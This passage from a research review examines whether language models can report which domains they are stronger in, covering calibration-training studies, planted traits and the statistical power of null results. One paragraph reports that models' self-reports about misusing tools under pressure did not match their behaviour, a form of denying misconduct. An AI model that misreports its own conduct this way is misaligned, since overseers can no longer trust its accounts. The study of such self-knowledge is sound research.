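Models in the Delegate Game are never asked which domains they are stronger in, and the scoring removes most of what their choices could reveal about domains. Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 biology questions right and 20 of 50 physics questions. It knows that it is better at biology, so it answers 40 of the biology questions and only 10 of the physics questions, choosing at random within each subject. Across all 100 questions, the expected correlation between its choices and correctness would be about 0.24. After Ackerman's control for subject, it would be zero. This is the right approach for testing whether a model responds to its uncertainty about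 a particular question, but a low score doesn't show whether the model knows its stronger subjects.

Kumaran and colleagues used questions from a single factual dataset and controlled for topic. Their measures of each question's topic and wording barely predicted GPT-4o's refusals on their own (pseudo-R² of 0.017), so the model wasn't refusing whole subjects. But these measures captured only 23 percent of the variation between questions. The researchers also don't report accuracy by topic, so it's unclear whether accuracy differed enough between topics for the refusals to reflect it.

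Cacioli's six tasks come closer to domains, although they cover types of thinking, such as learning or attention, rather than subjects like law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdraw delta ranged from +8.3 points on the learning task to +93.0 on the executive-function task, which included comparing numbers. The model got only two of the 88 executive-function questions wrong, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference in self-knowledge. The published figures imply that it withdrew both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 correct ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its withdraw delta would have been +43.

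Each model also saw each item only once, so the results don't show whether it would make the same choices again. When a figure depends on two errors, one different choice can change it greatly. GLM-5's withdraw delta of +59.1 on the social cognition task depends on only five wrong answers. Models with no errors on a task, such as DeepSeek R1 on four tasks, have no withdraw delta there because they have no wrong answers to withdraw.

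Like AUROC, even a reliable withdraw delta wouldn't show which tasks a model is stronger in. The share of all answers that it withdraws is more relevant. A model that knows its strengths should withdraw fewer answers in the tasks it is better at. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published figures imply these counts:

| Task | Accuracy | Answers withdrawn | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 86.7% | 8 of 98 | 8.2% |
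| Executive functions | 97.7% | 8 of 88 | 9.1% |

The model with the highest average withdraw delta thus withdrew about the same share of answers in both tasks, although it made far more errors in the first. Two tasks are too few to generalize from, but they show how a model can be good at catching its errors in one domain without its choices revealing that it is stronger there.

A version of the Delegate Game could directly test whether a model knows which domains it is stronger in. The model would see only the subject of the next question, then decide whether to answer it or delegate it to a teammate. Researchers would repeat this with teammates of different accuracy to find the point at which the model starts delegating in each domain. For example, it might delegate history questions only once the teammate is right 90 percent of the time, but mathematics questions at 60 percent. These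 switching points would form an implicit domain report, which researchers could compare with the model's measured accuracy and with the percentages it gives when asked. A general reluctance to delegate would raise all the switching points. This would mainly affect the level error and leave the order of the domains intact, unless the model never delegated.

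## Whether training can make the report informative

A model that describes its strengths badly may lack the information, or may not have learned to put it into words. Training can help separate these explanations. If a few thousand examples make a model's confidence more accurate, even in subjects the examples didn't cover, the model may already have had some of the information. If its confidence improves only in the trained subjects, the model may just have learned facts about them, much as the models in Yin and colleagues' study could repeat accuracies that the prompt supplied.

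A gain that carries over to a new subject can have other causes, though. Training on history questions could teach an overconfident model to lower all its confidence figures, which would improve its calibration in law even if it had learned nothing about law. Better discrimination in a new subject is stronger evidence, but it could still come from learning what is hard for models in general. To rule that out, researchers would have to follow Xiao and colleagues, who trained a second model on the first one's record and checked whether it did as well.

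### Training stated confidence

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately. They asked the model each training question ten times and counted how many replies matched the most common answer. They then set the target confidence to the model's accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement, plus a little random noise. For example, the model might be right on only 35 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions where eight of the ten answers matched, so it would learn to state a confidence of about 0.35 on those questions.

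The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TriviaQA. The researchers tested the models on new questions from these sets and on three sets kept out of training: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (clinical cases) and LegalBench. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Test set | Used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
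|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from changes in its confidence. AUROC rose by 0.11 to 0.24 on the trained sets but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on the new ones, and the gain on LegalBench was not statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse. The large calibration errors before training are somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers dropped many questions on which all ten answers agreed. This made the trained sets harder than the originals, and an overconfident model has a larger calibration error on harder questions.

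These figures also say something about domains. Calibration error, as an average of absolute gaps, can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence $\bar c$ and accuracy $\bar p$:

$$|\bar c-\bar p|\le \text{calibration error}.$$

After training, the model's average confidence was therefore within 0.08 of its accuracy on each of the three trained sets. Averaging its confidence by test set would give a nearly correct domain profile. On the new sets, the average could be off by as much as 0.18 to 0.20, enough to rank those sets in the wrong order.

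The model could have got the averages right on the sets it was trained on by learning one number for each set. The sets are easy to tell apart because one has up to ten answer options, one needs a whole number and one needs a short phrase. The higher AUROCs show that the model learned more than this, but not whether it learned about itself. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test whether another model could learn the same targets equally well.

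### From ratings to comparisons

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This resembles asking a model to choose between two domains. If a model had a single sense of its uncertainty and only needed to learn to express it, training on ratings should also improve its comparisons.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on ratings or comparisons alone mostly didn't improve the other. Training on ratings significantly improved its comparisons on only one of the three new test sets, and training on comparisons didn't improve the AUROC of its ratings on any of them. Training on both gave the best ratings, with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66. For Llama, training on both improved the ratings but not the comparisons.

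Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn ratings and comparisons as separate routines. Timing may also matter. A model gives its rating after writing an answer but makes the comparison before answering either question, so it has different information for each. A domain report differs even more from a rating, because the model gives it without seeing any question. Training on ratings therefore seems unlikely to improve domain reports much, although the study didn't include any.

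The variety of the training questions also mattered. Models that practised comparisons on one set of questions improved little or not at all on the other sets, and sometimes got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that training just gets the model to give a report it could already have made, because in that case practising on one set should have been enough.

### Separating knowledge from a habit of saying yes

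Training can also change how readily a model claims to know something, which can look like better self-knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues designed their study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), around this problem. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether the models knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched whether it answered correctly on 90.7 percent of the questions. However, it answered 92.7 percent correctly, so its claims would have matched more often if it had always claimed to know the answer.

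Their main measure, $d'_{\text{type2}}$, corrects for this. Let $H$ be the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and $F$ the share of wrongly answered questions that it claimed to know. Then

$$d'_{\text{type2}}=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The published figures for Gemini 3 Flash imply that $H$ is about 0.970 and $F$ about 0.884, which gives 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68. A model that becomes readier to say yes raises both shares. If its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, the difference stays the same.

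To train the models, Park and colleagues made many copies of each one with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answered the trivia questions and said whether it knew the answers, and earned points for the combination:

| | Claims to know | Denies knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

They then shifted the model's weights towards the changes that had earned the most points, and repeated the process. If they had rewarded only agreement between claims and results, a copy could have got full marks by answering every question wrongly and reporting that it knew nothing. The scoring they used gave a copy no benefit from answering wrongly on purpose.

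The method raised $d'_{\text{type2}}$ in all five small open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to a range of 0.89–1.02. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 without this training. Some of the models also became more accurate, but that can't explain the whole gain, because Qwen2.5 1.5B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly.

Further checks offer some support for the result. Park and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the reply itself, and the AUROC rose to about 0.75 in all three Qwen models. The untrained models were already above chance on this measure, which is some evidence that training built on information they had. The researchers also told the model, in a prompt not used in training, to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. Agreement between Qwen2.5 3B's refusals and its results rose from 60 to 78 percent. This figure doesn't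 correct for how readily the model refuses, so refusing more readily could explain some of the rise.

The test most relevant to self-knowledge used questions about invented events. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of these questions, then used only real trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. Knowing what models generally find hard would not help much in telling which invented facts this model had learned. The model's $d'_{\text{type2}}$ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and Park and colleagues conclude that it refers to its internal state.

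The other published figures make this much less convincing. After the training, the model answered 51.09 percent of the questions correctly, and its claims about what it knew matched its results on 48.97 percent. If it had said it knew none of the answers, the match would have been 48.91 percent. For both the 48.97 percent and the score of 0.65 to be right, the model must have claimed to know only about one answer in a thousand. The score would then depend on a handful of replies and show almost nothing about whether the model can recognize what it has learned.

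### A failed test and a later rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in a single reply the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten sampled replies. He preregistered the study, publishing his plan and criteria for success before collecting the results. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten answers and set a confidence target that rose with the number of correct answers, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for ten.

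These targets count correct answers, so they depend on an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as self-consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent but gets a target of 5 percent. The trained model therefore learned from whether its answers were correct as well as from its own uncertainty.

The plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95 percent. The trained model stated high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. These results met the preregistered criteria for stopping.

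Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, 729 of which had a target of 5 percent. The AUROC on new trivia questions was now 0.774, above the 0.701 he got from the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501. The successful model almost always gave a confidence of 5 or 95 percent. Its answers were right 22.3 percent of the time at 5 percent confidence and 77.1 percent of the time at 95. Its average confidence was still about 50 percent, almost the same as its accuracy, so even this crude signal could give the right figure for a whole domain.

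A success that follows a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a preregistered one because, after a failure, a researcher can change the filter, the targets or the training settings until something works. If ten useless changes each have a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Luck is not a very plausible explanation here, since the improvement was large, the shuffled targets had no effect, and a model can hardly learn to express low confidence without examples of it. But Cacioli chose the change after seeing the first results, used one model and one training run, and calls the finding exploratory.

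Training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence. Accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points, so the model may have started giving answers that are easier to judge. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, while accuracy rose from 54.2 to 77.4 percent. Training on 2,000 trivia questions probably didn't teach the model that much about academic subjects. The format of its answers also changed, which Cacioli lists as one possible cause of the accuracy gain. The transfer to new subjects is therefore the least certain part of the result.

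### Whether training brings out self-knowledge

None of these three studies shows that a trained model judges itself better than another model with the same training could judge it. *Looking Inward* (2024) made that comparison for other kinds of behaviour. Models trained to predict properties of their own replies predicted them better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the models' behaviour.

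More recent work is less favourable. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models from three open families on questions about their own behaviour, such as whether changing a prompt would change their answer. Their tasks also include estimating how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. They score each model by how much it improves on a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall rates, so a model gets no credit for always predicting the most common outcome. Training raised the combined score and transferred somewhat to tasks it hadn't covered, but tests across models suggested that the gains didn't consistently come from privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record gave narrow gains and changed the behaviour the model was meant to predict.

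### Planted dispositions

A model's natural strengths are a difficult test case because the model may have read about them, and because other models often share them. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving a model a new trait and then asking about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices that never described the tendency in words. The models could then report whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, builds on this experiment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

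Training a model to write insecure code comes closest to planting a weakness in a domain. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment with an open model from the Qwen family and asked it, among other questions, to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. They counted 85 percent of its replies as self-aware. However, writing insecure code is a habit, and a model that has it may still be able to write secure code. Reporting a habit could be easier than reporting how often one's attempts fail.

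Plunkett and colleagues planted traits that a model could not guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind, such as apartments or refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, and each character has a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. A character picks the option with the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight and $o_i$ the option's value on attribute $i$. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. The researchers then worked out from new choices which weights the models were actually using, and asked the models to state them.

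| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy's stated weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model's stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in stating the weights of other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations with the weights the trained model used. The results from the untrained copies show that common sense about what people want in an apartment barely helped. The models also had no access to their own choices when they stated the weights, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from those choices.

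The last row is direct evidence on whether training can bring out information that a model already has. The models practised on half of the characters, and the researchers tested them on the other half. Each character's weights were random, so the practice gave the models no facts about the characters in the test. It must have improved the way the models report. The practice also improved their reports about characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. That gain is less informative, because those preferences follow common sense and another model might describe them equally well.

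Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be introspecting, because training a model to choose small apartments might by itself make it more likely to say that it prefers them. Bozoukov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adding a single fixed vector to a model's activations was enough to make it describe itself as risk-seeking, and the vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. The models seem to have learned a separate self-description with each trait instead of using one general ability to describe themselves.

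Whether a model introspects may not matter much in practice. If a model that becomes better at law automatically becomes more likely to say that it is good at law, its reports will be informative either way.

### Planting a strength

None of the studies cited here has planted a strength in one domain and then asked for a domain report, but Plunkett and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so. A researcher would start with a model that is about equally accurate in two domains, such as maritime law and veterinary medicine. One copy would train on correct answers in law, another on correct answers in medicine, and a third would remain untrained. The training examples would contain only questions and answers, with no comments on how good the model is. The results might look like these invented ones:

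| Copy | Accuracy in law | Accuracy in medicine | Reported in law | Reported in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Trained on law | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Trained on medicine | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Let $p_L$ and $p_M$ be a copy's accuracy in law and medicine. The planted difference between the two trained copies is

$$G=(p_L-p_M)_{\text{law copy}}-(p_L-p_M)_{\text{medicine copy}}=0.30-(-0.30)=0.60.$$

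The same calculation with the reported figures gives 0.05 − (−0.03) = 0.08, so the reports reflect about 13 percent of the planted difference. A report based on what is hard for models in general would give zero, because both copies started with the same general knowledge and the researcher chose which one would become better at law. Compared with the untrained copy, both trained copies also rate themselves slightly higher in the domain they didn't study, and the subtraction removes this general rise.

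The biggest difficulty is that a model might rate itself higher in law just because it has recently seen many law questions. To test this, the researcher could train a fourth copy on the same questions with wrong answers. If that copy also rated itself higher in law while its accuracy there fell, the ratings would reflect exposure rather than strength.

Another drawback of real domains is that a few thousand examples may not make a strong model much better at law. Invented facts would be easier to teach. Park and colleagues already taught a model facts about invented events, but they asked it about one question at a time. A researcher could invent two countries, teach each copy of a model the history of one of them, and ask how well it would do on a test about each country. Neither country would appear in the model's earlier training data, so all copies would start with the same accuracy,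 close to zero.

The same copies could also take the betting and delegation tests proposed earlier, in which a model is given only the domain of the next question. If their choices followed the planted strength but their reports didn't, that would show that the copies have information about their strengths that they don't report. The researcher could then train them to report their measured accuracy in several other domains, and ask again about the two planted ones. If their reports now followed the planted strengths, the training would have taught them how to report information they already had, since it included no facts about either domain.

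## What a failure to report strengths shows

Suppose a researcher asks a model to estimate its accuracy in 20 subjects and finds no relation between its replies and its test results. Such a *null result* has at least five possible explanations, and only one of them is that the model lacks access to information about its strengths.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it over the others |
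|---|---|
| There was little model-specific to know | Other models' results predict the model's profile almost up to the noise ceiling |
| The test was too small or too noisy | A relation appears when researchers add domains and questions but change nothing else |
| The question or answer format failed to draw the information out | The model does better in another format that gives it no extra information |
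| The model has information about single questions but doesn't combine it | The model's domain report improves once it has rated typical questions from each domain |
| The model has no access to the information | Precise tests of a large model-specific difference find nothing in any format, although the same tests succeed with a model that is known to have the information |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If models differ little from one another in their strengths, that can explain why a model describes itself no better than it describes AI in general. But it can't explain reports as weak as those in Blandfort and Pawar's test of accuracy by subject, because some subjects were much harder than others for models in general, and a model could have reported those differences.

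### How small the effect could be

Let a model's accuracy in a domain, relative to its average, be the sum of a shared part $g$ and a model-specific part $u$ that are uncorrelated across domains. If $m$ is the model-specific share of the variance, the correlation between the model-specific part and the whole profile is

$$\mathrm{corr}(u,\,g+u)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(u)}{\mathrm{var}(g+u)}}=\sqrt{m}.$$

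Blandfort and Pawar estimated this share at 0.04 for accuracy by subject. If a model's report reflected exactly where the model differs from others but nothing about what is generally hard, it would therefore correlate at only 0.2 with the model's profile. With a noise ceiling of 0.85, the measured correlation would be about 0.17.

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes many domains. The usual test converts a correlation $r$ to $\operatorname{artanh} r$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ with $n$ domains, or 0.243 with 20 domains. A true correlation of 0.2 converts to 0.203, which is 0.84 standard errors above zero. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the measured value must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The test therefore has about a 13 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. This probability of detecting an effect that exists is called the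 test's *power*.

| Number of domains | Power to detect a correlation of 0.2 | 95% confidence interval around a measured correlation of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| 57 | 32% | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| 194 | 80% | −0.14 to 0.14 |

Even a test with all 57 MMLU subjects would miss the effect two times in three. A null result with 20 domains doesn't rule out even a correlation of 0.4, which would be useful in practice.

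Researchers can make up for a shortage of domains by testing more models, if the models' errors are independent. Twelve models tested on 20 domains each would then give about as much information as one model tested on 200. But models' reports often resemble each other, so one common misconception about a subject could affect all twelve.

### Removing the shared part

Another remedy is to subtract the other models' average accuracy in each domain, which leaves only the model-specific part. Perfect knowledge of that part would correlate at 1, instead of 0.2, with the true differences. But much of the sampling error remains, and it is now large compared with the differences.

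For example, suppose accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10 across domains. With a model-specific share of 0.04, the model-specific part has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the test has 100 questions per domain and accuracy is about 0.8, the standard error in each domain is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$, twice the size of the differences. The *reliability* of the measured differences, meaning the fraction of their variance that is real, is

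$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2+0.04^2}=0.2.$$

A perfect report would correlate at $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, with the measured differences. A researcher would need 37 domains to detect this correlation with 80 percent power, or 155 if the report's true correlation were 0.5. With 20 questions per domain, as in Blandfort and Pawar's test, the reliability in this example would be about 0.05. Raising it to 0.8 would take 1,600 questions per domain.

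These figures somewhat understate reliability if all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set of law questions lowers every model's score, so the subtraction also removes some of the sampling error. If the models' results on individual questions correlate at 0.4, the reliability in the example with 100 questions rises from 0.2 to about 0.3.

A large model-specific share doesn't make up for a small test either. In the airline evaluation mentioned earlier, the share was about 0.97, but the test had only seven situations. With so few, a measured correlation of zero for one model is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.75 to 0.75.

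### Constant replies and round numbers

A model can also have information about its strengths but lose it by rounding. Suppose its internal estimates average 80 percent across domains, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and it rounds them to the nearest ten. It will report 80 percent for almost 99 percent of domains, and identical reports cannot correlate with anything. If the estimates averaged 85 percent instead, about half would round to 80 and half to 90, and the reports would correlate with the estimates at 0.80. The same amount of information can therefore produce a null result or a strong one, depending on the average estimate.

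In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) show how much a single digit can leave out, although they studied affective states rather than abilities. They recorded 100 conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn, they asked the model separately how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, on a scale from 0 to 9. When they took the most probable digit as the rating, the ratings contained on average only 0.53 to 1.06 bits of information, depending on the state, out of a possible 3.32. If a model used two digits equally often, its ratings would contain 1 bit.

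Martorell and Bianchi also used the probabilities of the other digits to calculate an expected rating, $\sum_i i\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of digit $i$. This rating correlated more strongly with a probe of the model's activations than the most probable digit did (0.44 compared with 0.35 for happiness, and 0.39 compared with 0.28 for interest). Expected values could also reveal differences between domains that the most probable reply hides. For example, a model might put 60 percent of its probability on "80" and 40 percent on "90" for history, and 60 percent on "80" and 40 percent on "70" for mathematics. Its most probable reply is 80 both times, but the expected values are 84 and 76. Researchers who can't see the probabilities can approximate these values by asking many times with random sampling and averaging the replies.

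Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking the question changed what they were trying to measure. Their probe readings at the start of the rating differed from those at the start of an ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as far. The ratings were more closely related to the readings after the question than to those before it. However, the later readings come from the computation that produces the rating, so they may partly reflect the number the model is about to write.

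This matters less for a stable ability than for a passing state, since a question about law presumably doesn't change how good a model is at law. But it affects comparisons between reports and probes. If a researcher trains a probe on activations recorded while the model answers law questions, and then asks the model which domains it is stronger in, the activations may be quite different by the time it replies.

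### Modesty and denial

Training might also teach a model to sound modest. If the model took 20 points off every figure, only the level error would change, and the differences between domains would stay the same. But if it never rated itself above 70 percent, true accuracies of 90, 70 and 60 percent would become ratings of 70, 70 and 60, and the difference between the first two domains would disappear. If it rated itself at 50 percent in every domain, all the differences would disappear.

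None of the studies cited here shows that training has made models modest about their domain strengths, and Blandfort and Pawar found a flattering bias. The denial they found was about misconduct. On a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.00. It rose to 0.26 when models were asked about AI agents in general, and to 0.21 when they were asked which of two situations was riskier. Asking about AI agents in general hardly helped with accuracy by subject, so denial is unlikely to explain the models' failure to report their strengths.

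Blandfort and Pawar also borrowed a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model gave only the number of behaviors on a list that it would engage in, without identifying which ones. They then compared the counts for different lists to estimate the behavior of interest. The estimates' average correlation with actual behavior was again 0.00 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10). The experiment's four evaluations did not include accuracy, but at least for conduct, letting models answer without identifying specific behaviors did not reveal hidden knowledge.

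### Information that the model doesn't combine

A model may be able to judge its chances on a particular law question without having an overall estimate for law. Its reports about domains could then fail to match its profile of strengths, even if a researcher could recover that profile by averaging its ratings of single questions. Judging by Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI agents in general, the information their models failed to combine was mostly about what is difficult for AI agents in general.

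Arithmetic is probably not the obstacle for strong models, since two of them could summarize a complete record of results almost perfectly. A researcher could test this explanation by having the model write ten typical questions for each domain, estimate its chance of answering each one correctly and then give its domain report. If the report improved, the model had usable information that it normally doesn't combine.

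The model's questions would have to resemble those in the test, which is hard to achieve. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new test cases from the descriptions of the subjects, then tested the models on them. Accuracy on the new cases had a correlation of only 0.01 with accuracy on the original questions. A model could therefore be right about its ability in a subject and still fail to match the results on a particular set of 20 questions. But the correlation was still only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 had seen the original questions, so the new cases may have been a poor measure.

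### What makes a test of verbal knowledge fair

Psychologists face a similar problem when they claim that people use knowledge they can't report. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four criteria for a fair test of what people know:

- *Reliability*: factors that don't affect the behavior, such as a wish to make a good impression, shouldn't affect the answers.
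- *Relevance*: the questions should ask about the information that people actually use.
- *Immediacy*: the questions should come during the behavior or as soon as possible afterwards.
- *Sensitivity*: people should have the best possible conditions for retrieving the information, such as the same cues they had when they acted.

Relevance is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to pick the pair on the far right, and denied that its position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks argue that people may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new one if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, they were right that they had judged quality, and the researchers had asked about the wrong thing. Similarly, a model might have information about how often it fails at long calculations, but a researcher who asks about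 "business" and "chemistry" might never find out.

Researchers have reversed some null results in people by asking better questions. In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants draw cards from four decks, two of which pay more per card but lose money in the long run. The original researchers asked participants open questions about the game and concluded that participants had their first hunch about the good decks after about 50 cards on average. Other researchers later asked for a numerical rating of each deck. After 20 cards, 80 percent of participants gave their highest rating to a good deck, though people usually don't start to favor the good decks until around card 40.

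Bets were a less sensitive measure of awareness than verbal reports in this task. In a version where participants wagered £10 or £20 on each card, they preferred the good decks from about card 40 but didn't bet more on them until about card 70. The researchers concluded that the early choices were unconscious. Newell and Shanks find this implausible given the numerical ratings in other studies, and they suspect that participants kept their wagers low because they disliked losses.

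### How small samples create unconscious knowledge

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviews a literature that relies on null results. In these experiments, people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters recur, and people gradually get faster at finding the T in those. Afterwards they take an awareness test, for example trying to recognize the recurring arrangements. If they do no better than chance, researchers typically conclude that the learning was unconscious.

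Across 73 studies, 78.5 percent of the awareness tests were not significant, but the median sample was 16 people. Vadillo and colleagues pooled the tests that reported enough detail and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. A test with 16 people would detect an effect of that size about 21 percent of the time, close to the 21.5 percent of tests that were significant. A study would need 84 people to detect it 80 percent of the time. When they left out every significant test, the pooled effect was still 0.16, clearly above zero.

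The two measures also differed greatly in precision. Researchers usually measured search times over hundreds of trials, but the awareness test rarely had more than 24 or 40 trials. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose search times and awareness scores both depended on a single memory, with more random error in the awareness scores. The simulated people who scored at or below chance on awareness still searched about 70 milliseconds faster in recurring arrangements, compared with 100 for the whole group, so they seemed to have unconscious knowledge even though the simulation included none.

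A researcher would make the same mistake by selecting models whose domain reports look uninformative and then showing that these models' bets still follow their accuracy. Some of the models would have been selected only because of random error in their reports.

### Comparing bets with words

Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that studies contrasting what people do with what they report are only as convincing as their measures of the reports. To show that bets reveal knowledge that verbal reports don't, a researcher would have to match the two measures in content, timing and sensitivity.

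| | Unequal comparison | Equal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A report on law in general and a bet on one law question | A report and a bet on the same set of law questions |
| Timing | A report before the model sees any question and a bet after it has answered | Both at the same point |
| Sensitivity | One percentage per domain and the average of 100 stakes | The same number of replies, on equally fine scales |

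A model can appear to have hidden knowledge simply because one measure is more sensitive than the other. Suppose a model estimates its accuracy in every domain exactly and uses these estimates for both reports and stakes, but each reply contains a random error whose standard deviation is twice that of the true accuracies. One report per domain would correlate with the truth at $1/\sqrt{1+2^2}$, or 0.45. Averaging 100 stakes per domain would reduce the error to a tenth and raise the correlation to 0.98.

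With 20 domains, the stakes would give a significant result practically every time, and the reports only about half the time. A researcher who got a non-significant result from the reports might conclude that the model can't put its knowledge into words, even though both measures express the same estimate. Averaging the reports from 100 differently worded requests would remove the difference, unless the model made the same error every time. The researcher would also need a payoff that rewards accurate stakes, because with a linear bet even a perfect bettor's stakes may not show how confident it is.

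### When null results do count

Despite these objections, it should still be possible for evidence to count against verbal access. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss every failed report by saying that the researcher had asked the wrong question. In their reply to critics, Shanks and Newell reject the idea that the burden is on researchers to prove that influences on people's decisions are conscious. Their position is less persuasive for language models, because adults can usually report what they know when asked well, while models have no comparable record of describing their domain strengths.

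The weight of a null result depends on the power of the test. With 80 percent power and a 5 percent rate of false positives, a model that has verbal access will produce a null result 20 percent of the time, and a model without it 95 percent of the time. One null result is therefore 4.75 times as likely without access as with it, and three independent null results are about 107 times as likely. With 13 percent power, the ratio for one null result is only 1.09, so it would take 17 or 18 independent null results to provide as much evidence as one from a test with 80 percent power.

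Pooling the estimates would be better than counting the null results, because several small positive effects can together give clear evidence of an effect. The tests also have to be independent enough that they don't share the same flaws. If three of them use the same unsuitable prompt, they may all fail because of it.

A null result is also stronger evidence if the test has a working *positive control*, a case where the researcher knows that the information is available and the test finds it. Yin and colleagues' models could repeat accuracies supplied in the prompt, but this is a weak control because it doesn't show that the test would detect information held inside the model. Plunkett and colleagues' models could report planted preferences, which is closer to the control needed here. If a model could describe a planted preference but not a planted strength of similar size, the test's format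 would be an unlikely explanation for the failure.

The existing null results only partly meet these standards. Blandfort and Pawar decided in advance that an advantage of less than 0.05 in correlation would be too small to matter. Across their nine evaluations, when models saw the exact test material, asking them about themselves instead of AI agents in general changed the correlation by −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). This rules out an average advantage of 0.05 or more. But for accuracy by subject, there was hardly any model-specific difference to find. Moran and Whiting used many questions and models, but they looked within benchmarks rather than across domains. These results are evidence against a large amount of model-specific verbal access, but they don't settle whether models can report a large model-specific strength.

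Even a convincing finding that a model cannot report where it is more accurate would not rule out other kinds of self-knowledge. As Blandfort and Pawar note, accuracy depends on the answer key as well as on the model's response. A model could correctly predict its answer to every law question and still overstate its accuracy in law because it rates its wrong answers as correct.

### A minimum design

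To exclude the first four explanations, a study would need at least the following:

1. A large model-specific difference. The surest way to get one is to plant strengths, for example by teaching each copy of a model a different amount about each of 20 invented countries.
2. Enough domains, questions and copies to measure that difference reliably.
3. At least two ways of asking, such as percentages and choices between two domains, with many wordings of each. The researchers would choose the wordings using other domains and fix them before the main test.
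4. A condition in which the model rates typical questions from each domain before it gives its report.
5. Bets or delegation choices with the same content, timing and number of replies as the reports.
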